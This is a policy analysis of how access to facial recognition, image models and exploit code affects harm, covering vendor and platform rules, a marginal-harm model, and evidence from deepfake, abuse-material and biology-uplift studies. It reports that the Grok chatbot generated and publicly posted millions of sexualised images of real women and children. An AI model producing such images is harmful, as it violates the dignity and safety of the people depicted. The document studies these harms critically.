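Developers can do little about disputed uses by asking users to act responsibly. The GitHub page for OpenFace, a free facial recognition tool from Carnegie Mellon University, includes a request to "use responsibly". Its developers write that they do not support applications that violate privacy, but they have no way of checking how people use it.

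A face database is much easier to build for a small group. Someone who wants to recognise the 300 pupils of a school or the staff of an abortion clinic can copy their portraits from a yearbook or a website in an afternoon. The scarcity of large databases protects people from being named by a passer-by in a big city, but it does little to protect members of a group that someone has already chosen to target.

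It also doesn't protect people from being tracked without being named. A detector can find each person in a video frame, and a second model can turn their clothes and build into a list of numbers that a program can use to recognise the same person on the next camera. All of this software is free to download, but tracking people this way takes many cameras, which a shopping centre or a city government has and a lone stalker probably doesn't. Microsoft counts this as surveillance, since its definition of persistent tracking includes following people's movements "without identification or verification".

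### Companies that sell the missing part

Clearview and PimEyes both sell searches of databases that their customers could not build. Clearview's customers are now mostly government agencies, but The New York Times reported in 2020 that investors and their friends had used the app privately. One of them, the billionaire John Catsimatidis, used it to identify his daughter's date. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought under an Illinois privacy law, and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States.

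PimEyes sells face searches to anyone. A customer uploads a photograph, and the service returns other pictures of the same face from the open web, with links to where they appeared. It charged about $30 a month in 2022, when Hill tested it for the New York Times on a dozen journalists who had consented. It found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen.

PimEyes presents its face search as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, which is a real use. A woman who suspects that somebody has posted fake nudes of her has few other ways to find them. As with exploit code, the likely target of misuse can use the tool to defend herself. But when Hill tested the service, nothing stopped a customer from uploading someone else's photograph. One user told her that he looked up the real names of pornographic actresses and searched for explicit photographs of his Facebook friends.

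PimEyes could prevent much of this. Banks use liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. PimEyes could require each customer to pass such a check and then search only for that person's face, though it would lose the customers who want to look up other people. In 2023 it did start blocking searches for children's faces, after closing more than 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for children.

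In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how little work it takes to identify a stranger once such a service exists. Their project, I-XRAY, streamed video from a pair of Meta's smart glasses to a computer, which submitted the faces to PimEyes. A language model read the resulting web pages to work out a name, and a people-search site supplied an address and phone number. They tried it on strangers in public and released a video, but not the code. They did not train any models, and used only parts that were already on sale or free.

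Evidence of harm from consumer face search consists of incidents and demonstrations like these. There seems to be no count of how many people it has exposed to stalking or blackmail. Such a count would be hard to make because a victim usually can't tell whether a stalker got her name from a face search, a mutual friend or a delivery label. The 200 closed accounts are the closest available figure, but they include only the searches for children that PimEyes noticed. Harm from police use is better documented because arrests leave records. In January 2025 the Washington Post identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, but a list of known cases can't show how often this happens.

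### A European ban on collecting faces

The European Union's AI Act regulates the scarce part of facial recognition, the database of faces. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping is untargeted when a program collects every face it can find instead of looking for a particular person. As worded, the ban covers the way Clearview built its database, regardless of how the company's customers use the results.

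This approach avoids having to judge each search, but it does not cover recognition models. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude collections that nobody uses to recognise people, such as pictures for training a model. A platform could therefore host a training set of scraped faces without breaching this ban, although European privacy law might still forbid it.

### What sharing platforms prohibit

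GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* contain no clause on facial recognition or surveillance. They ban content that "violates the privacy of any third party", and GitHub's separate page on doxxing (publishing someone's private details) includes "personal biometric data" among the things users must not post about others. A file of names and facial templates would normally break these rules, but they don't cover a facial recognition model, because it is not a list of people. GitHub has therefore restricted, perhaps unintentionally, the part of a facial recognition system that is hardest to get.

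GitHub's moderators also consider whether the material is publicly available elsewhere. That is sensible for a politician's office address but works badly for faces. The pictures Clearview took were already public, and the harm came from gathering them in one place where people could use a face to find a name. A moderator who allowed face databases because their pictures were already on the web would have allowed Clearview's.

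Hugging Face has a similar privacy clause, which gives a "physical or email address" as its example and does not mention faces. Other parts of its policy give staff more discretion. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value and applies it to "how people's identities and expressions are represented", and ConductAtlas records a clause that lets the company moderate machine learning content outside its listed categories.

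Consent is a better test for facial recognition than misuse, because it addresses what people disagree about. But it is hard to apply when someone uploads a recogniser, since nobody yet knows whose faces it will match. It works well for a dataset of faces or a Space that searches a database of named people, because the platform's staff can ask the uploader whether the people included agreed. A duty to take precautions could reasonably begin with such cases.

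### Vendors that choose their customers

Companies that run facial recognition on their own computers can decide whom to serve. Microsoft lets any customer use face detection, but customers must apply to use face verification or identification. It accepts only those who already work directly with its account teams and select an approved purpose. Since June 2020 it has excluded police departments in the United States.

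Microsoft's code of conduct also prohibits building face databases through untargeted scraping, in almost the same words as the European ban. It forbids "persistent tracking of the individual" without "valid consent", and it bars police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft had earlier refused a Californian police department's request to use the technology this way. These rules address the dispute directly because they depend on who is using the system, whom they are searching for and whether there is consent. Microsoft can set such rules because it has a contract with each customer, whereas a stranger who downloads a model is covered only by a licence they may never read.

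Amazon has a narrower exclusion. The terms of AWS, its cloud business, describe a "moratorium" on police departments using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. The same terms also set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, the agency must publish a description of its use, and "sustained surveillance of a specific person" requires an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency.

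The two sets of terms are consistent only if some agencies don't count as police departments, and the FBI is apparently one of those agencies. When its use of Rekognition became public, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation of the moratorium. The moratorium therefore excludes a city detective but may not exclude a federal agent, although the effect on the person in the photograph is much the same.

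In 2020, Amazon announced its one-year moratorium to give Congress time to write rules, and Microsoft said its exclusion would last until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights. Both are still in force. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that a new bill would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems, though it would not settle what city police may do.

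Google mostly avoided choosing among customers by not selling facial recognition. Biometric Update reported in 2018 that Google had said it would not offer a general-purpose version "before working through important technology and policy questions", which left open the possibility of offering one later. The main exception was a service described in Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, which compared faces in professional media with a gallery that Google had compiled. Only approved media companies could use it, and Google Cloud shut it down on September 16, 2025. Earlier that year, Google had removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, so its restraint now depends less on a stated commitment.

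### When the vendor does not look

A company that runs a model may still not know how its business customers use it, because they often pay for the service on the understanding that the company won't examine their data. AWS, for example, promises to store and search customers' facial templates only at their direction, or as needed to run the service and obey the law.

According to leaked documents summarised in Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an Israeli military department sent the photos to an AWS data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The documents do not establish that Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention, nor do they show what human checks applied. AWS said it could not see its customers' workloads, and the Israeli military declined to comment.

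If AWS can't see what its customers are doing, it also can't detect the sustained surveillance that its terms restrict. The reported use may not have broken those terms, since an army is not a police department and probably not a "Law Enforcement Agency", which AWS defines as a body mainly concerned with criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. But AWS can know who a customer is without looking at any photographs, and for facial recognition that is often the most important fact, so the lack of visibility doesn't settle what AWS should have known. Microsoft collects this information on an application form before the customer's first search.

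### From vision research to surveillance patents

Some critics also examine the research that these products use. In the largest such study, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a long-running computer vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Most of the applications involved detecting humans, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*.

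The researchers also annotated a random sample by hand. It consisted of 100 papers and 100 citing patents, Kalluri told 404 Media when the work was still a preprint. In the published figures, reported by Nature Asia, 90% of the sampled papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The number of papers linked to patents that could enable surveillance rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to LatestLY.

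This is good evidence that inventors of surveillance technology draw on open research, and that such research is ordinary in the field rather than the work of a few rogue laboratories. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a patent may never become a product and extracting data about people can serve benign purposes, such as braking for pedestrians. The fivefold rise is in absolute numbers, and the conference itself published far more papers in the 2010s. The study also traces papers and patents rather than downloaded models, so it can't show what a platform adds by hosting the weights for a published method.

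The papers often called people "objects", which Birhane said had become a normal umbrella term, frequently synonymous with "people". A moderator who searches model cards for "surveillance" would therefore miss many of the relevant files. Uploaders of undressing tools often made their purpose obvious, but an uploader can honestly describe an object detector without indicating that a customer will use it to follow people.

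Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), one of the most widely used object detectors, and gave away its code and weights. It finds people, cars, dogs and other things in video quickly enough to keep up with a live camera. In his 2018 paper on the third version, he joked bitterly that companies would use such detectors to harvest personal information and that the military was also funding the research. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped working on computer vision because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

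Redmon objected to foreseeable uses of YOLO by capable institutions, and did not claim that anyone had misused it in the usual sense. No filter on a sharing site would have stopped those uses. His departure made little visible difference to the supply of detectors, since other developers released a fourth version two months later. He may still have been right to leave, but the quick release of a new version is a reason to doubt that a platform would reduce surveillance much by deleting general detectors. Deleting them would also hurt people who count wildlife or build safer cars.

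### What restrictions would cost

Some people need face recognition more than others do. OpenFace's developers were trying to help people with cognitive impairments understand their surroundings. Microsoft no longer offers general access to its tools for guessing emotion, gender and age from a face, but it keeps them for limited accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. In 2023 Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, told the New York Times how much he had valued an early version of an OpenAI system that described faces in pictures. He wanted only the information that sighted people in the room already had, but the app he used later began hiding faces for privacy reasons.

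Amazon and Microsoft both make an exception for missing people, which suggests that even companies wary of police use think the benefit is obvious. The results have been mixed. Delhi's police were widely praised in 2018 after a trial reportedly recognised nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. Later that year, they told the city's High Court that the system was only about 2% accurate. A false match in such a search can send investigators to the wrong family, but if someone checks the match, it is less dangerous than one that leads to an arrest.

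Journalists use the same services that alarm privacy advocates. In late 2023 Michael Colborne, a reporter with the investigative group Bellingcat, used PimEyes to look for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about three decades. In roughly half an hour he found recent pictures of a woman at a Berlin capoeira club. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024, after what they said was a tip from the public. Many people would approve of Colborne's search even though Klette had not consented to it. Requiring the subject's consent in every case would forbid such searches, and exempting journalists would require PimEyes to decide who counts as one.

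The best argument against tight restrictions is that outsiders need access to find faults. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a face. The worst one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. A follow-up audit a year later found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. The first audit probably helped, because Microsoft could see from it exactly where its system failed.

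Microsoft now approves its Face service for certain commercial and governmental purposes, but independent testing is not one of them. An auditor might get permission by asking, but would then depend on the goodwill of the company being audited. Anyone can test an open model without asking, which is a strong reason to keep recognition models downloadable. This reason does not extend to a searchable database of named strangers, because an auditor can measure errors with photographs of volunteers.

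### Three kinds of material under the platforms' rules

GitHub has adapted its rules to different kinds of material more carefully than Hugging Face has, especially for exploit code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes Hugging Face's ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and on content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems. Read literally, this could exclude a proof-of-concept exploit that GitHub welcomes, and perhaps a capable programming model. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it so literally, since its own staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack.

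The reporting process also serves some victims badly. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That is useful for arguing about a broken licence, but a woman who reports a sexual model of herself, or a dataset containing her face, draws attention to the file. If staff agree with her, they can remove the file or suspend the account. ConductAtlas also records a milder option, "Unranking the Content", which presumably makes the file less prominent.

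The table includes Microsoft because the two sharing platforms have no specific rule on who may use facial recognition.

| Material | Company | What the rules ban | What triggers action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual likeness | Hugging Face | Sexual content "created without explicit consent" | A report, or a clear violation that staff find | Removal, unranking, account suspension or termination |
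| Sexual likeness | GitHub | NCII and projects designed to make it | Evidence of purpose in the design, marketing, documentation or links | Removal, account suspension or termination; the owner can appeal |
| Exploit code | Hugging Face | Malicious code and content designed for unauthorised access | A report, or a clear violation that staff find | Removal, unranking, account suspension or termination |
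| Exploit code | GitHub | Direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm | Use in an attack; for dual-use code, very widespread abuse | Usually a login requirement first, with removal as a last resort; the owner can appeal |
| Face recognition and surveillance | Hugging Face | Content that violates a third party's privacy | A report, or staff judgement about consent | Removal, unranking, account suspension or termination |
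| Face recognition and surveillance | GitHub | Posting other people's "personal biometric data"; recognition software is allowed | A report, weighed against context and public availability | Removal, account suspension or termination; the owner can appeal |
| Face recognition and surveillance | Microsoft | Use by US police, untargeted scraping, tracking without valid consent | An application for access, or a report of abuse | Refusal of access or loss of the service |

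## Does easier access lead to more harm

Rules about uploads protect people only if easier access increases harm. This is the difference condition, and it is the hardest of the four to test because nobody can observe a 2026 in which Civitai and Hugging Face never existed.

### A simple model of marginal harm

The yearly harm from one kind of misuse is roughly

H = N × s × a × h

where N is the number of people willing to do it, s is the share of them who are able to, a is the number of times each of those people does it, and h is the harm each act causes. A platform's marginal harm is H with the platform minus H without it.

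The difficulty of using a model mainly affects who is able to misuse it. A simpler tool doesn't usually make someone want to create fake nude images of a colleague, but it enables people who already wanted to and didn't know how.

Suppose 10,000 people would make fake nudes of somebody they know if they could. With the platform's help, 4,000 of them (40%) succeed and make five pictures each, for a total of 20,000. For simplicity, we treat all the pictures as equally harmful. The platform accounts for all 20,000 only if none of those 4,000 people would have found another way to make them. If 20% would have, 800 people would have made 4,000 pictures anyway, so the marginal harm is 16,000 pictures. If 80% would have, the marginal harm is 4,000.

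These figures assume that the other source is just as good. If it is slower or charges for each picture, people might make two pictures there instead of five, and the platform would then make a bigger difference to how many are made.

| Users who would have found another source | Marginal harm if it is just as easy | Marginal harm if they make only two pictures each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 |
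| 20% | 16,000 | 18,400 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 13,600 |

If the substitute is worse, two thirds of the pictures in this example would not have been made without the platform, even if 80% of its users would have gone elsewhere.

The other quantities can change too. N may rise if people see others using a tool and start to think of it as normal. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material and works to remove it. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders report that AI lowers psychological barriers as well as practical ones. Treating h as a constant is the crudest part of the model. If a man makes fifty fakes of the same woman and keeps them on his computer, the fiftieth probably adds little to the harm done by the first, but a single picture sent round her school or office can do enormous damage.

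### Marginal risk as a framework

In early 2024, people were debating whether developers should release the weights of powerful models at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate focus instead on marginal risk, the misuse that open models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible.

An analyst who follows their framework first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how people already defend against it, before looking for evidence that open models add to the harm. Finally, the analyst judges how easily new defences could deal with the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

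Kapoor and his co-authors checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Researchers had shown, for example, that an open language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information was already on the public internet.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for digitally altered non-consensual intimate images (NCII), even though people had made such images with Photoshop for years and an earlier Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models could be tuned to a particular person, and once someone had shared the tuned model, people with no expertise could use it.

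The 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, writing in a personal capacity. Their conclusion about intimate images goes against those employers' interests, which makes it more convincing. They also argued that stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, because many can run on a phone or a laptop, but that cracking down on the distribution of models tailored to NCII is "feasible and warranted".

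*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, sets out the same six steps for people who decide how to release models, and repeats the finding that evidence of risk is often lacking. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but a hasty reader may still mistake the lack of evidence for proof that there is no marginal risk.

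They also acknowledged that the framework gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, covers only harms that people have already thought of, and can't make developers coordinate with sites like Civitai. The baseline also shifts with each release. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is slightly more useful to abusers than the last, every release has a small marginal risk, but the total change is large. Verdicts also go out of date. The one on software flaws was based partly on the authors not knowing of any criminals who had succeeded with open models, and it came two years before models could turn a patch into a working exploit.

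Assessing how much a platform contributes to harm requires a narrower comparison than assessing a developer's contribution. By the time a file reaches Hugging Face, the model it derives from is usually public, so the comparison should measure how much harm the platform adds by hosting the file, making it searchable or running the model.

### What each kind of study can establish

The table ranks the available designs from weakest to strongest as evidence that access causes harm.

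| Design | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count of tools | Supply | Whether people use the tools, and for what |
| Record of use | Downloads, requests or pictures | Whether the victims are real, and what users would have done otherwise |
| Victim report or survey | Harm that reached someone | Which tool caused it, and whether victims became more numerous or only more willing to report |
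| Before-and-after comparison | The change when access changes | What else changed at the same time |
| Randomised trial | The effect of access on what people can do | Whether anybody would do it outside the laboratory |

Of these designs, only a randomised trial rules out other causes, but no ethics board would let researchers give a nudifier to a randomly chosen half of a group of stalkers. Trials can therefore measure s, the share of people able to cause harm, but not H, the harm itself. Victim surveys come closest to measuring H but provide almost no evidence about its cause. Connecting access to harm therefore requires combining designs, and the connection will partly be a matter of judgement.

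### Counting models of real people

The best count of tools for intimate images is in *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They used Civitai's API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, and found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times. Wagner and Cetinic found almost the same number of models using the site's "person of interest" flag.

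Press reports often pair this total with the claim that 96% of the models targeted women, but that figure comes from a different sample. The Oxford researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image model, discarded those that hardly anyone used, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They classed 2,083 as deepfake models, and 2,008 of those imitated women. The percentage is probably about right for all 34,439 models, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models were also of women, but nobody has checked them all.

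Some of the models depicted people who were not celebrities. More than 1,000 had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers. Nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, and one had shared 975.

Training such a model took little effort. Model descriptions and Civitai's guidance mentioned as few as 20 pictures, and one video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That was a top-end gaming card at the time, so the researchers' phrase "consumer-grade laptop" slightly understates the hardware needed. The advertised time is also likely to be a best case. Most users didn't need to train a model, because they could download someone else's for free.

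It is harder to say how much harm 15 million downloads represent. One user may have downloaded 500 models and barely used them, while another made 10,000 pictures with a single model. Some users only wanted harmless pictures, such as an actor in a space suit. The tags are little help in judging what the models were for. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai didn't allow explicit pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit tags. The site's gallery is a poor measure for the same reason. Wagner and Cetinic collected more than 40 million pictures that users had posted there, but anyone who followed the rules would have kept explicit fakes of real women off the site.

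The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models accounted for just under a tenth of total downloads, so interest extended beyond a few film stars whose fakes were already easy to find. This makes it less plausible that every user could have found an equivalent elsewhere, since a ready-made model of a minor Instagram user may exist in only one place.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month the company Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated identifiable people. The release of a better and more adaptable base model can probably explain the jump, but Civitai's existence can't, because the site had been open since November 2022. Still, the people who made those add-ons had an established site to share them on. The upload count can't separate the effects of the model and the site, which may well depend on each other.

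### Reports of abuse and what makes them rise

Organisations that receive reports of child sexual abuse material have published the longest series of figures. The reports concern harm, or something close to it, but many of the increases in their number reflect changes in who reports and how.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where American companies report child sexual abuse material. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon accounted for most of the 22-fold rise in 2025. It submitted 1.1 million of that year's reports, which NCMEC says concerned possible abuse material that the company had detected in datasets for training AI. These reports contained no information that the police could use.

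Bloomberg looked into the 380,000 reports that Amazon made in the first half of that year. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, all of them were about known pictures of real victims, which Amazon found by comparing its training data with a database of digital fingerprints, and none were about AI-generated pictures. The pictures showed real but old crimes, and the number of reports rose because Amazon had started looking for them.

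Without Amazon, the 2025 total is about 400,000, still six times the total for 2024. Those reports are also a mixture, including more than 7,000 about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, more than 30,000 about users who had tried to generate it, and more than 12,000 about training data. The first two figures are much better evidence of misuse than the 1.5 million figure.

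IWF's figures are smaller and more carefully compiled, because its analysts look at each picture. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-generated pictures and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 14%. From 2024 to 2025, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

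| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 26,385% |
| Still pictures | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | down by about a third |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |

The total for 2024 and the fall in still pictures follow from the other figures by subtraction. All four rows describe the same year, so someone could quote the second to show an explosion or the third to show a decline. The videos are the best evidence of a real change, because hardly any realistic ones existed in 2024. The fall in still pictures is weak evidence of improvement, because one busy forum can supply thousands of pictures, and whether analysts happen to examine it can determine whether the total rises or falls. The fall has already reversed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*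 (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still pictures in the first half of 2026.

Detection errors, by contrast, make the AI count too low. IWF's analysts record a picture as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. As fakes become more realistic, analysts will class more of them as photographs, and the undercount will grow.

Children's own reports may be the most useful series, because they come from identifiable victims who were upset enough to seek help. Under-18s in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual pictures of themselves to be taken offline, and since 2025 they have been able to indicate that they believe a picture is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 397 such reports in all of 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, so the rate roughly doubled. Analysts confirmed that the material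 was criminal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

Even so, some of the rise may come from children learning that they can make a report. Under-18s also reported more sexual extortion in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so there were more cases in which fake pictures could appear. The category covers any kind of editing, including Photoshop, and the children rarely know what software the culprit used, let alone where he got it.

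### Surveys of young people

Surveys don't depend on victims coming forward, which makes them better for judging scale. *Harm without limits* cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the children's rights network ECPAT, which estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries this was one child in 25. The total must be an extrapolation from a sample, but even if it is several times too high, it is far larger than the number of reports any hotline receives, and the 397 reports to Report Remove are evidently a tiny fraction of cases.

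Other surveys are easier to misinterpret. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their own age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites an American survey in which 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Neither figure is close to the share of students who were victims, because one incident in a school of 1,000 can lead hundreds of students to answer yes.

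Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so they can't show a rise without an earlier survey that asked the same questions. But it's very unlikely that as many as one child in 25 was a victim when a convincing fake took a skilled person several hours to make.

### The Grok episode

Model-sharing sites make models easier to get, but users still have to know that the sites exist. In the winter of 2025–26, a mass-market product removed that obstacle too. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on his social network, X. In late December, users began to flood that account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts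 the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the non-profit's researchers sorted 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, with the help of AI. They classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the sample to the 11 days from December 29 to January 9 and reports an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children.

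With a random sample of that size, the sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000. The definition creates more uncertainty than the sampling. "Sexualised" covers bikinis as well as nudity, some of the people may have been invented, and others may have asked for pictures of themselves. The number of images that meet the definition of NCII is certainly below 3 million, but nobody knows by how much.

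Even a tenth as many pictures would be a lot for 11 days. By comparison, people took more than two years to download Civitai's celebrity models 15 million times. Downloads and pictures aren't equivalent, but someone who downloads a model still has to do some work to make a picture with it.

The episode is the best available evidence against the assumption that everyone who wants such pictures already gets them. Free undressing tools had been easy to find online for years, but people used Grok on this scale as soon as it was convenient. If most of them had already been using those tools, they would have had little reason to switch to a chatbot that posted the results publicly. However, nobody measured how many fakes the same people had made before, or whether use of other tools fell in January. Many of the bikini pictures were also milder than what a nudifier makes, and the people who made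 them might never have looked for one.

Grok probably did more than raise the share of people able to cause harm. Users could see one another's requests and join in, so the number willing may have grown too. The number of acts per person must also have grown, because each took only a sentence. Grok is therefore an imperfect comparison for a Hugging Face Space, which strangers seldom find by accident and where users can't see one another's requests. The 789 sexual requests that AI Forensics logged at its decoys in a week are a more realistic guide to traffic at an obscure page, though the total across Hugging Face's many pages could be much higher.

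X restricted the feature on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people.

IWF's analysts found that offenders on dark web forums, which require special software to visit, advised one another against making abuse material with Grok and other services that run on a company's computers. Some forums banned people who tried. The offenders feared that the company would keep records and that the police would trace them. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 downloadable models, including some that reproduced known victims. These models can run offline and leave no record.

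The risk of being exposed held these people back more than a lack of skill did. A file of weights therefore helps them a lot, while a hosted tool helps them little, however easy it is to use. A teenager acting on a grudge from a phone gets much more help from the hosted tool than from the weights.

### A trial with 153 novices

A biology experiment provides a contrasting case and has a much stronger design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic,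 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Independent staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

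Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though more of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), and they finished that task about six days sooner.

The models may still have helped. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to finish, and with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for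 these models and users.

This trial is especially relevant to marginal harm because the comparison group, which had no AI, still had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, as a would-be abuser would. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone keep cells sterile is apparently a better way to learn the technique than reading a description, however good.

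### Obstacles that information doesn't remove

Making know-how easier to get may do little to increase the number of people who can cause harm when something else is scarce. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a fake nude and another 1,000 want to make a dangerous virus. In each group, 5% know how, and a new model raises this to 90%. Everyone in the first group already has a photograph and a phone, so the number who can do it rises from 50 to 900. In the second group, only ten people have a laboratory, the materials and the practical skill. Almost all of those ten will have learned the procedure along the way, so the model might raise the number who can do it from nine to ten.

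Hong's participants had an easier task than the people in this example because the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. The trial therefore tested whether AI could replace training, but not whether people could obtain the equipment. Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, citing two earlier studies in which language models did not add significantly to what people could find online.

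Biology may still be the larger worry. In the formula, h is so large that H may rise a lot even if s hardly moves. One more person able to start an epidemic could cause more harm than every nudifier on the internet. The trial gives reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made many more people able to start one, but it can't settle how many would be too many.

Later models may also remove obstacles that these models did not. In the DNA task, participants struggled because the models often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents. Those mistakes reflect failures of knowledge and reasoning, areas where models have improved quickly, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that already make fewer of them. They also name augmented reality, which could guide beginners through the physical steps, and software that operates automated laboratory equipment, which could remove the need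 for manual work. Users will also get better at asking for help; two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

Using the models more is unlikely to help on its own, since the participants who used them most did no better at growing cells than the rest. But the trial ended in August 2025, so its result is no reassurance about an open-weight model released at the end of 2026.

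### When the model was the last obstacle

The evidence fits a pattern in which easier access increases harm most when the model, or the skill to run it, was the only thing a willing person lacked. Someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate already has the photograph, a phone and an audience. Beginners in a virus laboratory lack much more than information, and a face recognition model adds little for a stalker who has no database of names. Exploit code falls in between, because it mainly helps attackers who have everything else they need.

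The ages of the people police identify also suggest that easier access leads to more harm. *Harm without limits* describes a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 that affected more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In Spain in 2023, 11 boys were involved in making or circulating fake nudes of 20 girls. If ease of use made no difference, one would expect the culprits to be people who could already make such images without these tools, such as adults who were good with Photoshop. Police may catch careless teenagers more easily than careful adults, which would exaggerate the pattern, but it is hard to believe that many of these boys would otherwise have learned photo editing.

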